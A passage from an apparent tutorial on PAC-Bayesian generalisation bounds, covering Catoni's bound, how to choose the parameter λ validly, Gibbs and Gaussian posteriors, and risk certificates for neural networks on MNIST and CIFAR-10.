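λ[Φ(ρ(R)) − ρ(r)] − KL(ρ‖π) ≤ ln(1/ε).

Rearranging and dividing by λ gives Φ(ρ(R)) ≤ ρ(r) + A/λ. Φ is increasing, so applying its inverse to both sides gives the exact form. The confidence level enters the proof only in step 5.

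We apply Markov's inequality once, to the single random variable exp(S), however many posteriors there are. The drawback is that the inequality uses only the expectation of exp(S), so it can overstate the probability that the bound fails. In the coin-tossing example, exp(S) never exceeds 1.111, so the bound cannot fail at ε = 0.01, where the threshold is 100.

For a single predictor and identically distributed examples, the first four steps lose nothing, so the gap between the bound and the truth comes from the fifth, Markov's inequality. With 200 errors on 1000 examples and ε = 0.01, the exact form gave R(θ) ≤ 0.2402. But a predictor whose true risk is 0.2402 makes 200 errors or fewer with a probability of only about 0.14%, a seventh of the 1% allowed. John Langford's binomial tail bound inverts the exact probability and gives 0.231 for the same data. Maurer also calls Markov's inequality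 the loosest step in his own, closely related proof. Foong and colleagues show that no choice within the general theorem reduces to the binomial tail bound when the posterior equals the prior, and conclude that matching it would take a new proof technique.

### The companion theorems from the same inequality

The proof of the bound in expectation, Theorem 1.2.1, has a different last step. By Jensen's inequality, exp(E[S]) is at most E[exp(S)], which is at most 1, so E[S] ≤ 0. Therefore, for any rule that assigns a posterior ρ to each sample, the average of λ[Φ(ρ(R)) − ρ(r)] − KL(ρ‖π) over samples is at most zero. Since Φ is convex, a second application of Jensen's inequality moves the average inside Φ. The bound has no ln(1/ε) term because the proof does not use Markov's inequality.

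For the single draw of Theorem 1.2.7, the proof changes at step 3. Averaging exp(U) under the prior is the same as averaging exp(U − ln(ρ/π)) under the posterior, because the density ratio cancels. (If ρ gives no weight to some predictors, the second average may be smaller but not larger.) Hence the expectation of exp(U − ln(ρ/π)) over both the sample and the draw is at most 1. Markov's inequality then applies directly to the drawn θ̂, so step 4 is unnecessary.

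This cancellation also gives another way to do step 3. In *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, van Erven (2014) starts from the average under the posterior and uses Jensen's inequality to move that average into the exponent, which turns U − ln(ρ/π) into ρ(U) − KL(ρ‖π). This proves the half of the Donsker–Varadhan formula that the bound needs, but it does not show which posterior attains the maximum.

### Losses between 0 and 1

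Only step 1 used the fact that the loss is always 0 or 1. For a loss x anywhere in between, and any t > 0, the chord argument given earlier yields

exp(−tx) ≤ 1 − x(1 − exp(−t)).

Taking expectations with t = λ/n shows that each example contributes a factor of at most 1 − R(θ)[1 − exp(−λ/n)]. Lemma 1.1.1 then follows as before, except that it is now an inequality even when the examples are identically distributed. The other four steps are unchanged.

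Maurer proved a more general version: the expectation of any convex function of n independent variables between 0 and 1 rises or stays the same when each variable is replaced by a coin flip with the same mean. The proof uses the fact that every point of the n-dimensional cube can be written as a weighted average of its corners, where all coordinates are 0 or 1, and that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) adds that the argument extends to variables with any countable number of possible values.

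The extension is valid for every loss in the range, but it can make the bound looser than necessary. Suppose a predictor has a loss of exactly 0.2 on every example. Its empirical risk then equals its true risk, so there is no sampling error. With λ/n = 0.427, the true exponential moment per example is exp(−0.0854) = 0.918, but the proof uses 0.930, the value for a loss that is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The exact form therefore gives the same 27.4% in the running example whether the average loss of 0.2 comes from a loss of 0.2 on every example or a loss of 1 on a fifth of them.

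### The Hoeffding form, and its cost at low risk

Replacing step 1 with Hoeffding's lemma gives the Hoeffding form. The lemma states that if X is a loss between 0 and 1 with mean p, then K(t) = ln E exp(t[p − X]) is at most t²/8. To prove this, we first note that K(0) = 0 and that the slope of K at 0 is the mean of p − X, which is also 0. The second derivative K″(t) is the variance of X after its distribution is reweighted in proportion to exp(−tX). A variable in [0,1] has variance at most 1/4 under any distribution, so K″(t) ≤ 1/4. Integrating twice from 0 gives K(t) ≤ t²/8.

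With n independent examples and t = λ/n, the logarithms add up to

E exp(λ[R(θ) − r(θ)]) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

Now set U(θ) = λ[R(θ) − r(θ)] − λ²/(8n), whose exponential moment is at most 1. Steps 2 and 3 go through word for word. Step 4 drops out, because R enters linearly and ρ(U) already contains ρ(R). Markov's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − ε and for every ρ,

λ[ρ(R) − ρ(r)] − λ²/(8n) − KL(ρ‖π) ≤ ln(1/ε),

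and dividing by λ gives ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + λ/(8n) + A/λ. This is the proof in Alquier's tutorial.

This form is loose at low risk because it bounds the variance by 1/4. For a predictor with a true risk of 0.02, the variance of the zero-one loss is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, about a thirteenth of that bound. The table shows the effect on the logarithm of E exp(λ[R(θ) − r(θ)]) for n = 1000 and λ = 427.

| True risk | Exact logarithm | Hoeffding's limit | Exact, divided by λ | Hoeffding, divided by λ |
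|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| 0.02 | 1.6 | 22.8 | 0.004 | 0.053 |

The last two columns are in units of risk. The exact column gives R − Φ(R), and the Hoeffding column gives λ/(8n). The first is never larger than the second, so the exact form is never worse than the Hoeffding form at the same λ. The two values are nearly equal at a true risk of 0.5. At a true risk of 0.02, the Hoeffding form adds more than five percentage points, while the exact difference is less than half a point. A smaller λ reduces λ/(8n) but increases A/λ.

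The contrast is sharpest for posteriors with no training errors at all. Here the best λ in the exact form is infinitely large, and part of Catoni's Theorem 1.2.8 states the result: with probability at least 1 − ε, every ρ with ρ(r) = 0 satisfies

ρ(R) ≤ 1 − exp(−A/n).

In this limit, Step 1 reduces to the fact that a predictor with true risk R gets all n examples right with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. For A = 14.6 and n = 1000, the bound is 0.0145, while the Hoeffding form with the best λ gives √(A/(2n)) = 0.085. If n grows a hundredfold with A fixed, the first bound falls by a factor of about 100 and the Hoeffding bound by a factor of 10.

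### Other exponential moments

Independence and the range of the loss appeared only in step 1. The remaining steps work for any function f of the predictor and the sample. If E exp(f) is at most c for each fixed θ, then with probability at least 1 − ε every posterior satisfies

ρ(f) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(c/ε).

Seldin calls this the PAC-Bayes lemma and treats the choice of f as the main design decision, since one must be able to bound the exponential moment of f. Catoni's f is λ[Φ(R) − r], with c = 1. Taking λ[R − r] with c = exp(λ²/(8n)) gives the Hoeffding form, and taking n times the binary kl between r and R leads to Seeger's inequality. For unbounded losses, the later steps stay the same, but one needs an assumption that keeps the exponential moment finite.

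Weakening the independence assumption also requires changing only step 1. *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (2011) extends Maurer's lemma to sequences whose terms may depend on one another, provided that the expectation of each term, given the earlier ones, stays fixed. The same condition suffices for Lemma 1.1.1 because, conditional on the first n − 1 losses, the last factor exp(−λXₙ/n) still has an expectation of at most 1 − R(θ)[1 − exp(−λ/n)]. We can therefore replace that factor with its bound and repeat the argument for the one before it. The ten copies of each photograph violate the condition, since the first copy determines the losses on the other nine.

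### Is it only a union bound?

Catoni reports that statisticians were sometimes suspicious of the PAC-Bayesian approach, and that some argued elementary union bounds could provide essentially everything it delivered. He concedes that a simpler union bound argument proves the same results if the prior puts its weight on separate points and the posterior is a point mass. But he replies that priors and posteriors without point masses are worth having, and that a union bound alone "could hardly" yield the more advanced results in the monograph, which Catoni calls "local" and "relative" bounds.

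The concession is easy to check. Give predictor θ the share π(θ)ε of the error probability, and apply Lemma 1.1.1 and Markov's inequality to each predictor separately. With probability at least 1 − ε, every θ then satisfies

R(θ) ≤ Φ⁻¹(r(θ) + [ln(1/π(θ)) + ln(1/ε)]/λ).

This is the exact form for a point mass, with the same constants. Van Erven finds an advantage for the union bound. With a countable set of predictors, one can choose λ after seeing the data without the correction that the exact form requires, for the same reason as with a single fixed predictor.

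The two methods give different bounds when ρ spreads its weight over more than one predictor. Seldin splits the divergence into two terms: the average of ln(1/π(θ)) under ρ, minus the entropy of ρ, which measures how widely ρ spreads its weight. A union bound includes the first term but doesn't subtract the second. Suppose the prior is uniform over a million predictors, and 10,000 of them err on exactly 20% of a sample of 1000. The union bound uses ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 for each. A posterior spread evenly over the 10,000 has an entropy of 9.2, so its divergence is only 4.6. At λ = 427 and ε = 0.01, the union bound gives 0.284 and the exact form gives 0.260. The guarantees differ slightly, because the union bound limits the true risk of each of the 10,000 predictors and the exact form limits only their average true risk.

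In this example, a union bound can have the same complexity term as before, ln 100 = 4.6, if the million predictors fall into 100 groups of near copies and we keep only one predictor from each group. Catoni makes a similar point about a single parameter between 0 and 1. With a uniform prior and a posterior spread evenly over an interval of length 1/1024, the divergence is ln 1024 = 6.9. A union bound over the midpoints of 1024 such intervals has the same complexity term, and its guarantee applies to a deterministic predictor.

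But this works only if the user can specify the groups before seeing the data. For one parameter, a regular grid is enough. In a neural network, how precisely each weight must be set depends on the other weights and on the data, so a sensible grid is hard to specify in advance. With the PAC-Bayesian bound, the user can choose the width of ρ in every direction after seeing the data, and the penalty depends on the precision actually used. Catoni's reply is right on this point, though the advantage is a large practical one rather than a difference in principle.

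The local bounds support the reply more strongly. Step 2 requires a prior that does not depend on the sample, but the prior need not be known. Catoni therefore uses one that gives more weight to predictors with a low *true* risk, with density proportional to exp(−βR(θ)) relative to a known prior, for some β > 0. This distribution cannot be computed, so the proof needs a second stage that bounds the divergence from it by computable quantities. One resulting bound, Corollary 1.3.2, has no divergence term. It states that for β below n/2, the true risk of the Gibbs posterior with λ = β, averaged over samples, is at most 1/(1 − 2β/n) times its average training error. With n = 1000 and β = 100 the factor is 1.25, so an average training error of 0.2 implies an average true risk of at most 0.25.

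"Hardly" is a judgement, and Catoni does not prove that a union bound could never give this result. A union bound could also split ε into shares that depend on the unknown risks. The difficulty is in the second stage, which has to compare the average of exp(−βR) over the whole set of predictors with the average of exp(−βr). The Donsker–Varadhan formula handles such averages directly, and there is no obvious substitute for it in an argument that takes the predictors one at a time.

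## Choosing the parameter λ

The user has to fix λ before seeing the data, and a poor choice makes the bound much looser. In the running example, the exact form gives a bound of 0.357 at λ = 100, 0.274 near λ = 410 and 0.393 at λ = 2000.

The curve is flat around its lowest point. Every λ from 280 to 600 gives a bound below 0.28, and halving or doubling the best λ gives 0.292. So λ only needs to be roughly right, and most of the remedies below rely on this.

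### The best λ for a given posterior

The calculation is easiest for the Hoeffding form, ρ(r) + λ/(8n) + A/λ. The two terms that contain λ have a constant product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at

λ = √(8nA),

where the bound is ρ(r) + √(A/(2n)). In the running example, λ = 342 and the bound is 0.2855. A λ that is c times too large or too small multiplies the penalty √(A/(2n)) by (c + 1/c)/2, which is 1.25 for c = 2 and only 1.06 for c = √2.

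For the exact form, Catoni sets the derivative of the logarithm of the bound to zero. With x = λ/n, this gives

ρ(r)[exp(x) − 1] = exp(xρ(r) + A/n) − 1.

This equation has no simple solution, but x is usually well below 1 and A/n is smaller still. Expanding both exponentials to second order, and dropping A/n wherever it is squared or multiplied by x, leaves

xρ(r) + x²ρ(r)/2 = xρ(r) + A/n + x²ρ(r)²/2.

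The terms xρ(r) cancel, and solving for x gives

λ = √(2nA / (ρ(r)[1 − ρ(r)])).

This is 427 in the running example, while the best value is near 411. The formula is the Hoeffding one with 1/4, the largest possible variance of a coin flip, replaced by the variance ρ(r)[1 − ρ(r)], so the two agree at a training error of one half. The approximation gets worse at low training error, because A/n is no longer small compared with xρ(r). With ρ(r) = 0.02 it gives λ = 1221, when the best value is about 1025, but using 1221 raises the bound only from 0.0538 to 0.0543.

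At least one online copy of Alquier's tutorial misprints the Hoeffding formula for λ in the example with finitely many predictors. It puts the logarithm in the denominator, giving √(8n/(C² ln(M/ε))) instead of √(8n ln(M/ε))/C, where C is the largest possible loss. For the tutorial's own numbers (M = 100, n = 1000, ε = 0.05 and C = 1), the correct λ is 247 and the misprinted one is 32. The smaller value raises the gap from 0.062 to 0.238 and the bound from 32.2% to 49.8%. The tutorial's bound on the next line is correct, as is the λ in its Gaussian example.

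### Why the best λ may not be picked afterwards

Both formulas contain A, which includes the divergence of a posterior ρ that the user chose with the data. The formula for the exact form also contains the training error. A different sample would have given a different ρ and so a different best λ, but the theorem covers only one λ at a time. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) warns against running gradient descent on λ, because that makes λ a random variable, which violates the theorem's assumption.

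The best λ can be used if it can be computed before seeing the data. With a uniform prior over M predictors and a point mass as posterior, the divergence is ln M for any data, so λ can be set to √(8n ln(M/ε)). In Alquier's Gaussian example, the best λ depends on how far the posterior mean m is from zero. The tutorial therefore considers only means of length at most B and computes λ from B.

An advance guess can serve the same purpose. Suppose the user in the running example guesses the training error correctly but expects a divergence of 20 when it is actually 10. The formula then gives λ = 555, and the bound at this λ is 0.277, about a third of a percentage point above the minimum. The guess may come from earlier experiments or held-out data, but not from the n examples in the bound.

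Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, find the mistake of tuning λ afterwards in two published extensions of McAllester's bound to unbounded losses, one by Guedj and Pujol and one by Hellström and Durisi. Both pairs derived a bound for a fixed λ and then inserted the λ that minimised it. Hellström and Durisi later repaired their proof with a different argument.

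### Recognising the mistake in a reported figure

A reader who knows n, ρ(r), the divergence and ε can compute the formula's minimum over λ. For the running example, this is 0.2738 in the exact form and 0.2855 in the Hoeffding form. If a paper reports exactly this minimum and uses the plain ln(1/ε), its λ was probably chosen from the data. In the Hoeffding form, papers with this mistake often show no λ, because minimizing over it gives ρ(r) + √((KL + ln(1/ε))/(2n)). Valid bounds of this shape for arbitrary posteriors have another term under the root, usually a logarithm of n.

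The curve is so flat that a user who had fixed λ = 400 in advance would also report 0.2738, so a single near match proves little. The values of λ are better evidence. A λ fixed in advance is usually a round number or a simple function of n, and it is the same for every posterior trained on the same sample. If λ is 427.3 for one network and 388.1 for the next, and each value agrees with the formula for the best λ, somebody computed them from the results. A reported figure below 0.2738 would indicate a different problem, because no λ in the exact form can produce it.

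The faulty figure can still be a valid bound at a lower confidence level. The variant of the exact form that holds for all λ at once adds ln(2 + √(2n)) to A. Leaving out this term is the same as multiplying the error probability ε by 2 + √(2n), which is 46.7 for n = 1000. A bound of 0.2738 reported at 99% confidence is therefore proven only at 53% confidence. At ε = 0.05 the product exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The true failure rate may be much lower, but the theorem does not show it. Adding the missing 3.84 to A and minimising again restores 99% confidence and gives a bound of 0.284.

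### Grids

The oldest remedy is to fix a list of L values of λ in advance and allow the bound for each value to fail with probability ε/L. By the union bound, the user can then choose the best λ on the list after replacing ln(1/ε) with ln(L/ε), which adds ln L to A. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) calls this "relatively standard", and Seldin sets it as an exercise for a bound that uses the empirical second moment of the loss.

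Since λ only needs to be roughly right, a short list of values is enough. The grid 128, 256, 512, 1024 adds a penalty of ln 4 = 1.39 and gives a bound of 0.279 in the running example, at λ = 512. Alquier also considers the grid of all integers from 1 to n. It contains a value almost equal to the best λ, but the penalty grows to ln 1000 = 6.91 and the bound rises to 0.291. Alquier prefers a geometric grid, the powers of e between 1 and n, and traces it to Langford and Caruana. For n = 1000 this grid has seven values, and one of them, e⁶ = 403, happens to be close to the best λ.

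A finite grid needs an upper end, and with few training errors the best λ can lie far above n. Catoni avoids choosing one by using an infinite geometric grid: λ = αᵏ for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a ratio α > 1 fixed in advance. The grid can start at 1 because smaller values of λ give a bound above 1 for any usual ε. The union bound now needs unequal shares. The k-th value gets the fraction 1/[(k + 1)(k + 2)] of ε, and these fractions sum to 1. This leads to the main part of Theorem 1.2.8: with probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior ρ satisfies

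ρ(R) ≤ the smallest value over k of [1 − exp(−(αᵏρ(r) + A + ln[(k + 1)(k + 2)])/n)] / [1 − exp(−αᵏ/n)].

The extra term grows slowly with λ, roughly like 2 ln ln λ. The table applies the theorem to the running example with α = 2.

| λ | k | Added to A | Bound with this λ fixed in advance | Bound from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7 | 4.28 | 0.328 | 0.362 |
| 256 | 8 | 4.50 | 0.282 | 0.301 |
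| 512 | 9 | 4.70 | 0.276 | 0.286 |
| 1024 | 10 | 4.88 | 0.307 | 0.314 |

The smallest value is 0.286, at λ = 512. Most of the increase over 0.274 comes from the added logarithm, since 512 is a good choice of λ. A finer grid with α = √2 gives a larger value, 0.289, because the best choices of λ now have higher k and smaller shares of ε.

With a well-chosen fixed λ, the exact form gives a bound of 0.2738, which is 1.2 percentage points lower than the Hoeffding form's 0.2855. Searching for λ over the grid raises the exact form's bound by 1.2 points, so it is no better than the Hoeffding form with a λ that was guessed without searching. If both forms use the grid, the Hoeffding bound is 0.302, and the exact form's bound is 1.6 points lower.

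Theorem 1.2.8 also has an explicit version without a minimum. To derive it, Catoni uses the fact that for any λ above 1, some grid value lies between λ/α and λ, and then inserts a near-optimal λ. Rounding λ down to the grid multiplies the complexity term by α, which loosens the bound considerably here. With α = 2 the explicit formula gives 0.326, and even the best α lowers this only to about 0.30. The formula is useful for studying how the bound behaves as n grows, but evaluating the grid is better for computing a number.

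### Bounds that hold for all λ at once

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues remove the need for a grid when losses lie between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 6 is the exact form minimized over all λ > 0, with ln(ξ(n)/ε) in place of ln(1/ε), where ξ(n) lies between √n and 2 + √(2n). For n = 1000, this change adds at most ln 46.7 = 3.84 to the logarithmic term, about the same as a grid of 47 values adds.

The proof uses the binary kl, the KL divergence between two coin flips. For each λ, the quantity λ[Φ(ρ(R)) − ρ(r)] that Catoni's proof controls is at most n times the binary kl between ρ(r) and ρ(R). If the true risk is the larger of the two, equality holds at one particular λ. An inequality of Seeger's, with a constant improved by Maurer, bounds n times the binary kl by KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ξ(n)/ε), so it also bounds the quantity for all λ simultaneously. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues acknowledge that Germain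 and colleagues made the same observation in 2009, and that Catoni (2015) and Foong and colleagues proved it by other means, though none of them stated it as a PAC-Bayes bound.

The next table compares the costs in the running example.

| Values of λ allowed | Added to A | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance near the best | 0 | 0.274 |
| 128, 256, 512, 1024 | 1.39 | 0.279 |
| Powers of e from 1 to 1000 | 1.95 | 0.279 |
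| Powers of two from 1 to 1024 | 2.40 | 0.281 |
| All λ > 0 | 3.84 | 0.284 |
| All powers of two from 1 upwards | 4.70 at λ = 512 | 0.286 |
| Integers from 1 to 1000 | 6.91 | 0.291 |

A short grid is best if the user knows roughly where the best λ will lie. Otherwise the bound for all λ is the simplest choice at this sample size. Its penalty grows like half the logarithm of n, so the infinite grid has a smaller penalty for very large samples. For a million examples, with A and ρ(r) unchanged, the penalty is 7.3 for the bound for all λ and about 5.5 for the powers of two. At that sample size, either penalty has little effect on the bound.

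The same paper derives simpler formulas from Theorem 6. One is the linearised form for all λ at once, which gives 0.299 in the running example. Another has no λ at all: with A′ = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ξ(n)/ε),

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + A′/n + √(2ρ(r)A′/n).

This gives 0.304, compared with 0.284 from Theorem 6. If we replace ξ(n) by √(π(n + 1)), where π ≈ 3.14, Theorem 6 holds for all sample sizes simultaneously, so users can watch the bound as data come in and stop when they like the result. At n = 1000 this replacement adds 0.18 to A′, and the bound still rounds to 0.284.

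For bounds whose best λ has no explicit formula, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues divide up the possible samples instead of the values of λ. They round the divergence up to the next whole number k and fix the best λ for each k from 1 to n in advance. The rounding adds at most 1 and splitting ε equally among the n cases adds ln n, for a total of at most 1 + ln n. In the running example, this method gives 0.306 for the Hoeffding form, slightly worse than the 0.302 from the grid. It is more useful for unbounded losses, where Theorem 6 does not apply.

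Later work also uses the version for all λ, without obviously making it tighter. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) includes a Catoni bound that holds simultaneously for every posterior and every positive scale parameter. Lamb and colleagues point out that minimising such a bound over λ does not amount to choosing among separately valid bounds, because the theorem already covers the minimum.

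*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) simplifies the formula further and proposes two bounds without λ. One, "Tighter Refined Pinsker", gives 0.293 in the running example with the same A′. The other, "Refined Tolstikhin-Seldin", becomes the formula displayed above when solved for the true risk. Both are easier to minimise than Theorem 6 but looser.

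Finite grids are also still used. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) learns policies for choosing experiments. Because the best λ depends on the learned policy, the paper divides the error probability across a grid of λ values and optimises λ and the policy together.

### The λ of the certificate and the λ of the learning rule

For a given posterior, λ affects only the certificate, the upper limit that the user reports. A bad choice makes the certificate loose but leaves the predictor unchanged. For the Gibbs posterior, λ also determines how strongly the learner favours predictors that fit the sample. Alquier warns that a bad λ then harms the predictions as well. If the bound is not tight, the λ that minimises it will probably not give good predictions.

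The following example shows how this can happen. Let n = 1000 and ε = 0.01, and suppose that a share e⁻²⁰⁰ of the prior lies on good predictors, which err on 10% of examples both in the sample and outside it. All the others err on 30%. The Gibbs posterior shifts to the good predictors once λ exceeds 1000, because their lower training error then outweighs their small share of the prior. At λ = 209 the posterior is still almost entirely on the poor predictors, its divergence from the prior is nearly zero, and the bound is 0.345. At λ = 1700 it is on the good predictors, but the divergence is 200 and the bound is 0.382, which is about the lowest value possible with the good predictors. A user who minimises the bound therefore gets an error rate of 30%. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, would lead to a λ above 1000 and an error rate of 10%.

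The bound is lower for the worse predictor because it increases with the distance from the prior, whether or not moving away from the prior caused any overfitting. Tuning λ cannot always compensate for such a prior. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) computes how much prior weight a given certificate requires at any λ. With the Hoeffding form, n = 1000 and ε = 0.01, a certificate of 10% requires at least one ten-millionth of the prior to lie on predictors with a training error of at most 20%.

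Experiments with neural networks also show that the best λ depends on what the user wants from the predictions. Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, trained image classifiers on four standard data sets and put a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights. The posterior narrows as λ grows, until only the trained network remains. The largest λ almost always gave the best test accuracy, but the λ that gave the true labels the highest likelihood varied between data sets. On all but one data set, a λ that improved calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) lowered accuracy.

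Pitas and Arbel also found that Catoni's bound followed the test error closely as λ changed. They centred the prior on the trained weights and computed the bound on separate examples. Centring the prior there removes the distance between the prior and posterior means, which is the main reason a small λ would lower the bound and often the largest part of the divergence. Their result therefore doesn't show that minimising the bound would work with a prior chosen before training.

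A large λ can also do harm. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (2026) studies a related learning rule for data with random label errors. Its parameter multiplies the complexity instead of the training error, so a small value corresponds to a large λ. When the best predictor errs on 10% of examples, the paper's upper bound on the rule's error as the sample size tends to infinity is 16.6% for a parameter of 2, 27.8% for 1 and 47.8% for 1/2. With too little weight on complexity, the rule keeps fitting the noise however much data it has.

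The user can tune λ for good predictions and still have a valid certificate, because the two can use different values of λ. Catoni's theorem holds for every posterior ρ, including a Gibbs posterior whose λ was chosen by cross-validation on the same n examples, so no correction is needed. Only the λ in the certificate must be fixed in advance, or come from a grid or from the bound for all λ. In the constructed case, cross-validation might select λ = 1200 for the learning rule. With the certificate's λ fixed beforehand at 1700, the user would then have a predictor with an error rate of 10% and a valid upper limit of 38.2%.

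## Choosing the prior and the posterior

With λ fixed, the certificate depends on the average training error ρ(r) and the divergence KL(ρ‖π). There is a formula for the best posterior given a prior, but none for the prior itself. In the experiments below, the prior usually determines whether a certificate is useful.

### The Gibbs posterior and why it is hard to sample

As noted earlier, the Gibbs posterior ρ_λ minimises all three forms of the bound. Its density relative to π is exp(−λr(θ))/Z, where Z is the prior average of exp(−λr(θ)), so every posterior ρ satisfies

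ρ(r) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ = −(ln Z)/λ + KL(ρ‖ρ_λ)/λ.

Only the last term depends on ρ. It is the cost of using a posterior other than ρ_λ.

In the running example, with n = 1000 and λ = 427, each additional training error multiplies the density by exp(−0.427) ≈ 0.65. If two predictors have equal prior weight, one with 210 errors therefore gets about 1.4% of the posterior weight of one with 200 errors.

The formula is simple, but Z is an average over every possible setting of the parameters, and a neural network has millions of parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing Z by taking a random walk through the parameters that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior weight. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009) decided against this in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers* because nobody knows how many steps the walk needs, so the approximation error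 is uncontrolled. The problem is worse for a certificate, because the theorem covers the distribution that the user actually draws from, and after a finite walk nobody can compute that distribution's density or its divergence from the prior.

### Gaussian posteriors

The usual solution is to restrict ρ to a family with a simple density, nearly always Gaussians. By the identity above, the best Gaussian is the one with the smallest divergence from the Gibbs posterior. Alquier points out that this is a variational approximation, a standard tool of Bayesian statistics. The theorem holds for every posterior, so the certificate stays valid, but it may be looser.

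The earlier formula for the divergence between two Gaussians extends from one parameter to d. If the prior has mean m₀, and σ and s are the same in every direction, then

KL(ρ‖π) = ‖m − m₀‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)[s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²)].

For example, let d = 100, σ = 1 and s = 0.5, and let the two means be 3 apart. The distance contributes 4.5 and the narrowing contributes 31.8, for a total of 36.3. With s = 0.9, the narrowing contributes only 1.0 and the total is 5.5.

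Alquier also bounds how much a wide posterior can increase the training error. If moving θ by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then ρ(r) exceeds the training error at the mean by at most Ls√d. In a neural network, noise in some weights increases the error much more than noise in others, so practitioners usually give every weight its own s and train it along with the mean. This doubles the number of trained parameters.

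### Estimating the training error by sampling

ρ(r) has an exact formula for linear classifiers with Gaussian posteriors, but not for neural networks, so for these the user draws m sets of weights from ρ and averages their training errors. This average may be too low by chance, so the user needs an upper limit on ρ(r). John Langford and Rich Caruana showed in 2001 that, with probability at least 1 − ε′ over the draws, the binary kl between the sampled average and ρ(r) is at most ln(2/ε′)/m. The user solves for the largest ρ(r) that satisfies this and puts it into the bound. The final certificate can fail because of an unlucky data set or unlucky draws, so its error probability is the sum of the original bound's error probability and ε′.

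Suppose the training error of 0.2 in the running example is an average over random draws, and the user still wants 99% confidence. Splitting the allowed failure probability of 0.01 equally between the data and the draws raises the bound at λ = 427 from 0.274 to 0.276. Allowing for sampling error then raises it to 0.291 with 10,000 draws, or to 0.280 with 150,000.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues used 150,000 draws in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020). They allowed an error probability of 0.025 for the data and 0.01 for the draws, so their certificates hold with 96.5% confidence. A paper that reports the sampled average as if it were ρ(r) does not account for the sampling error.

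### A Gaussian prior centred at zero

Without prior knowledge of the weights, zero is a natural centre for a Gaussian prior. Germain and colleagues used such a prior for linear classifiers, which predict a label y of +1 or −1 from the sign of w·x. Their prior and posterior both have standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the posterior is centred at the learned weight vector w. The divergence is then ½‖w‖², so the divergence of 10 in the running example corresponds to a weight vector of length about 4.5.

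With C = λ/n, minimising Catoni's bound means minimising

C Σᵢ F(yᵢ w·xᵢ/‖xᵢ‖) + ½‖w‖²,

where F(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds a. This closely resembles the objective of the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide margin between two classes:

C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ) + ½‖w‖².

The penalty on w is the same as the support vector machine's. The losses differ for badly misclassified examples, where F levels off at 1 while the support vector machine's loss keeps growing. Because F is not convex, gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum, so Germain and colleagues ran it from 10 random starting points, or 100 when C was large.

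They compared three algorithms. PBGD1 centres the prior at zero and minimises Seeger's bound. PBGD2 uses half of the data to find a better centre for the prior and minimises Seeger's bound on the other half. PBGD3 minimises the Catoni objective above, with C chosen by cross-validation. They tested the algorithms on 19 two-class problems with 104 to 4,062 training examples each. The classifiers combined simple threshold rules, and the baseline was AdaBoost, a standard method for combining such rules. The table gives averages over the 19 problems, with bounds at 95% confidence.

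| Algorithm | Test error of w | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| PBGD1 | 11.1% | 31.7% |
| PBGD2 | 9.6% | 20.7% |
| PBGD3 | 8.6% | 36.8% |
| AdaBoost | 10.8% | 47.1% |

The table gives Seeger's bound for every algorithm, including PBGD3, so the experiment tests Catoni's bound as a learning rule but not as a certificate. PBGD3 had the lowest average error but a higher bound than PBGD1 and PBGD2, because cross-validation let its posterior move further from the prior. On most individual problems, the differences in test error were not statistically significant.

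The bounds apply to the randomised classifier, which does worse than w. The randomised classifier's test error averaged 17.3% under PBGD1. The guarantee for w is twice the bound, because w makes the same predictions as the majority vote of a Gaussian centred on it.

### A prior trained on held-out data

PBGD2 had by far the lowest bounds, and later work on neural networks used its method. The user splits the data, trains a network on one part and centres the prior on the trained network. The posterior may use all the data, but the bound must be computed on the part not used to train the prior's network. In the formula, n is the size of that part.

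Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested this on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. For MNIST they also tried priors centred on random initial weights. The table shows the lowest certificate they obtained in each setting, with the test error of the same randomised network.

| Data and network | Centre of the prior | KL per example | Certificate | Test error |
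|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | random weights | 0.138 | 31.6% | 9.2% |
| MNIST, fully connected | trained on 50% | 0.001 | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | random weights | 0.104 | 21.7% | 5.1% |
| MNIST, convolutional | trained on 50% | 0.0001 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | trained on 50% | 0.0035 | 29.0% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | trained on 70% | 0.0004 | 23.8% | 21.6% |
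| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | trained on 50% | 0.0009 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

These certificates also use Seeger's bound. The version of Catoni's exact form that holds for all λ would give nearly the same numbers.

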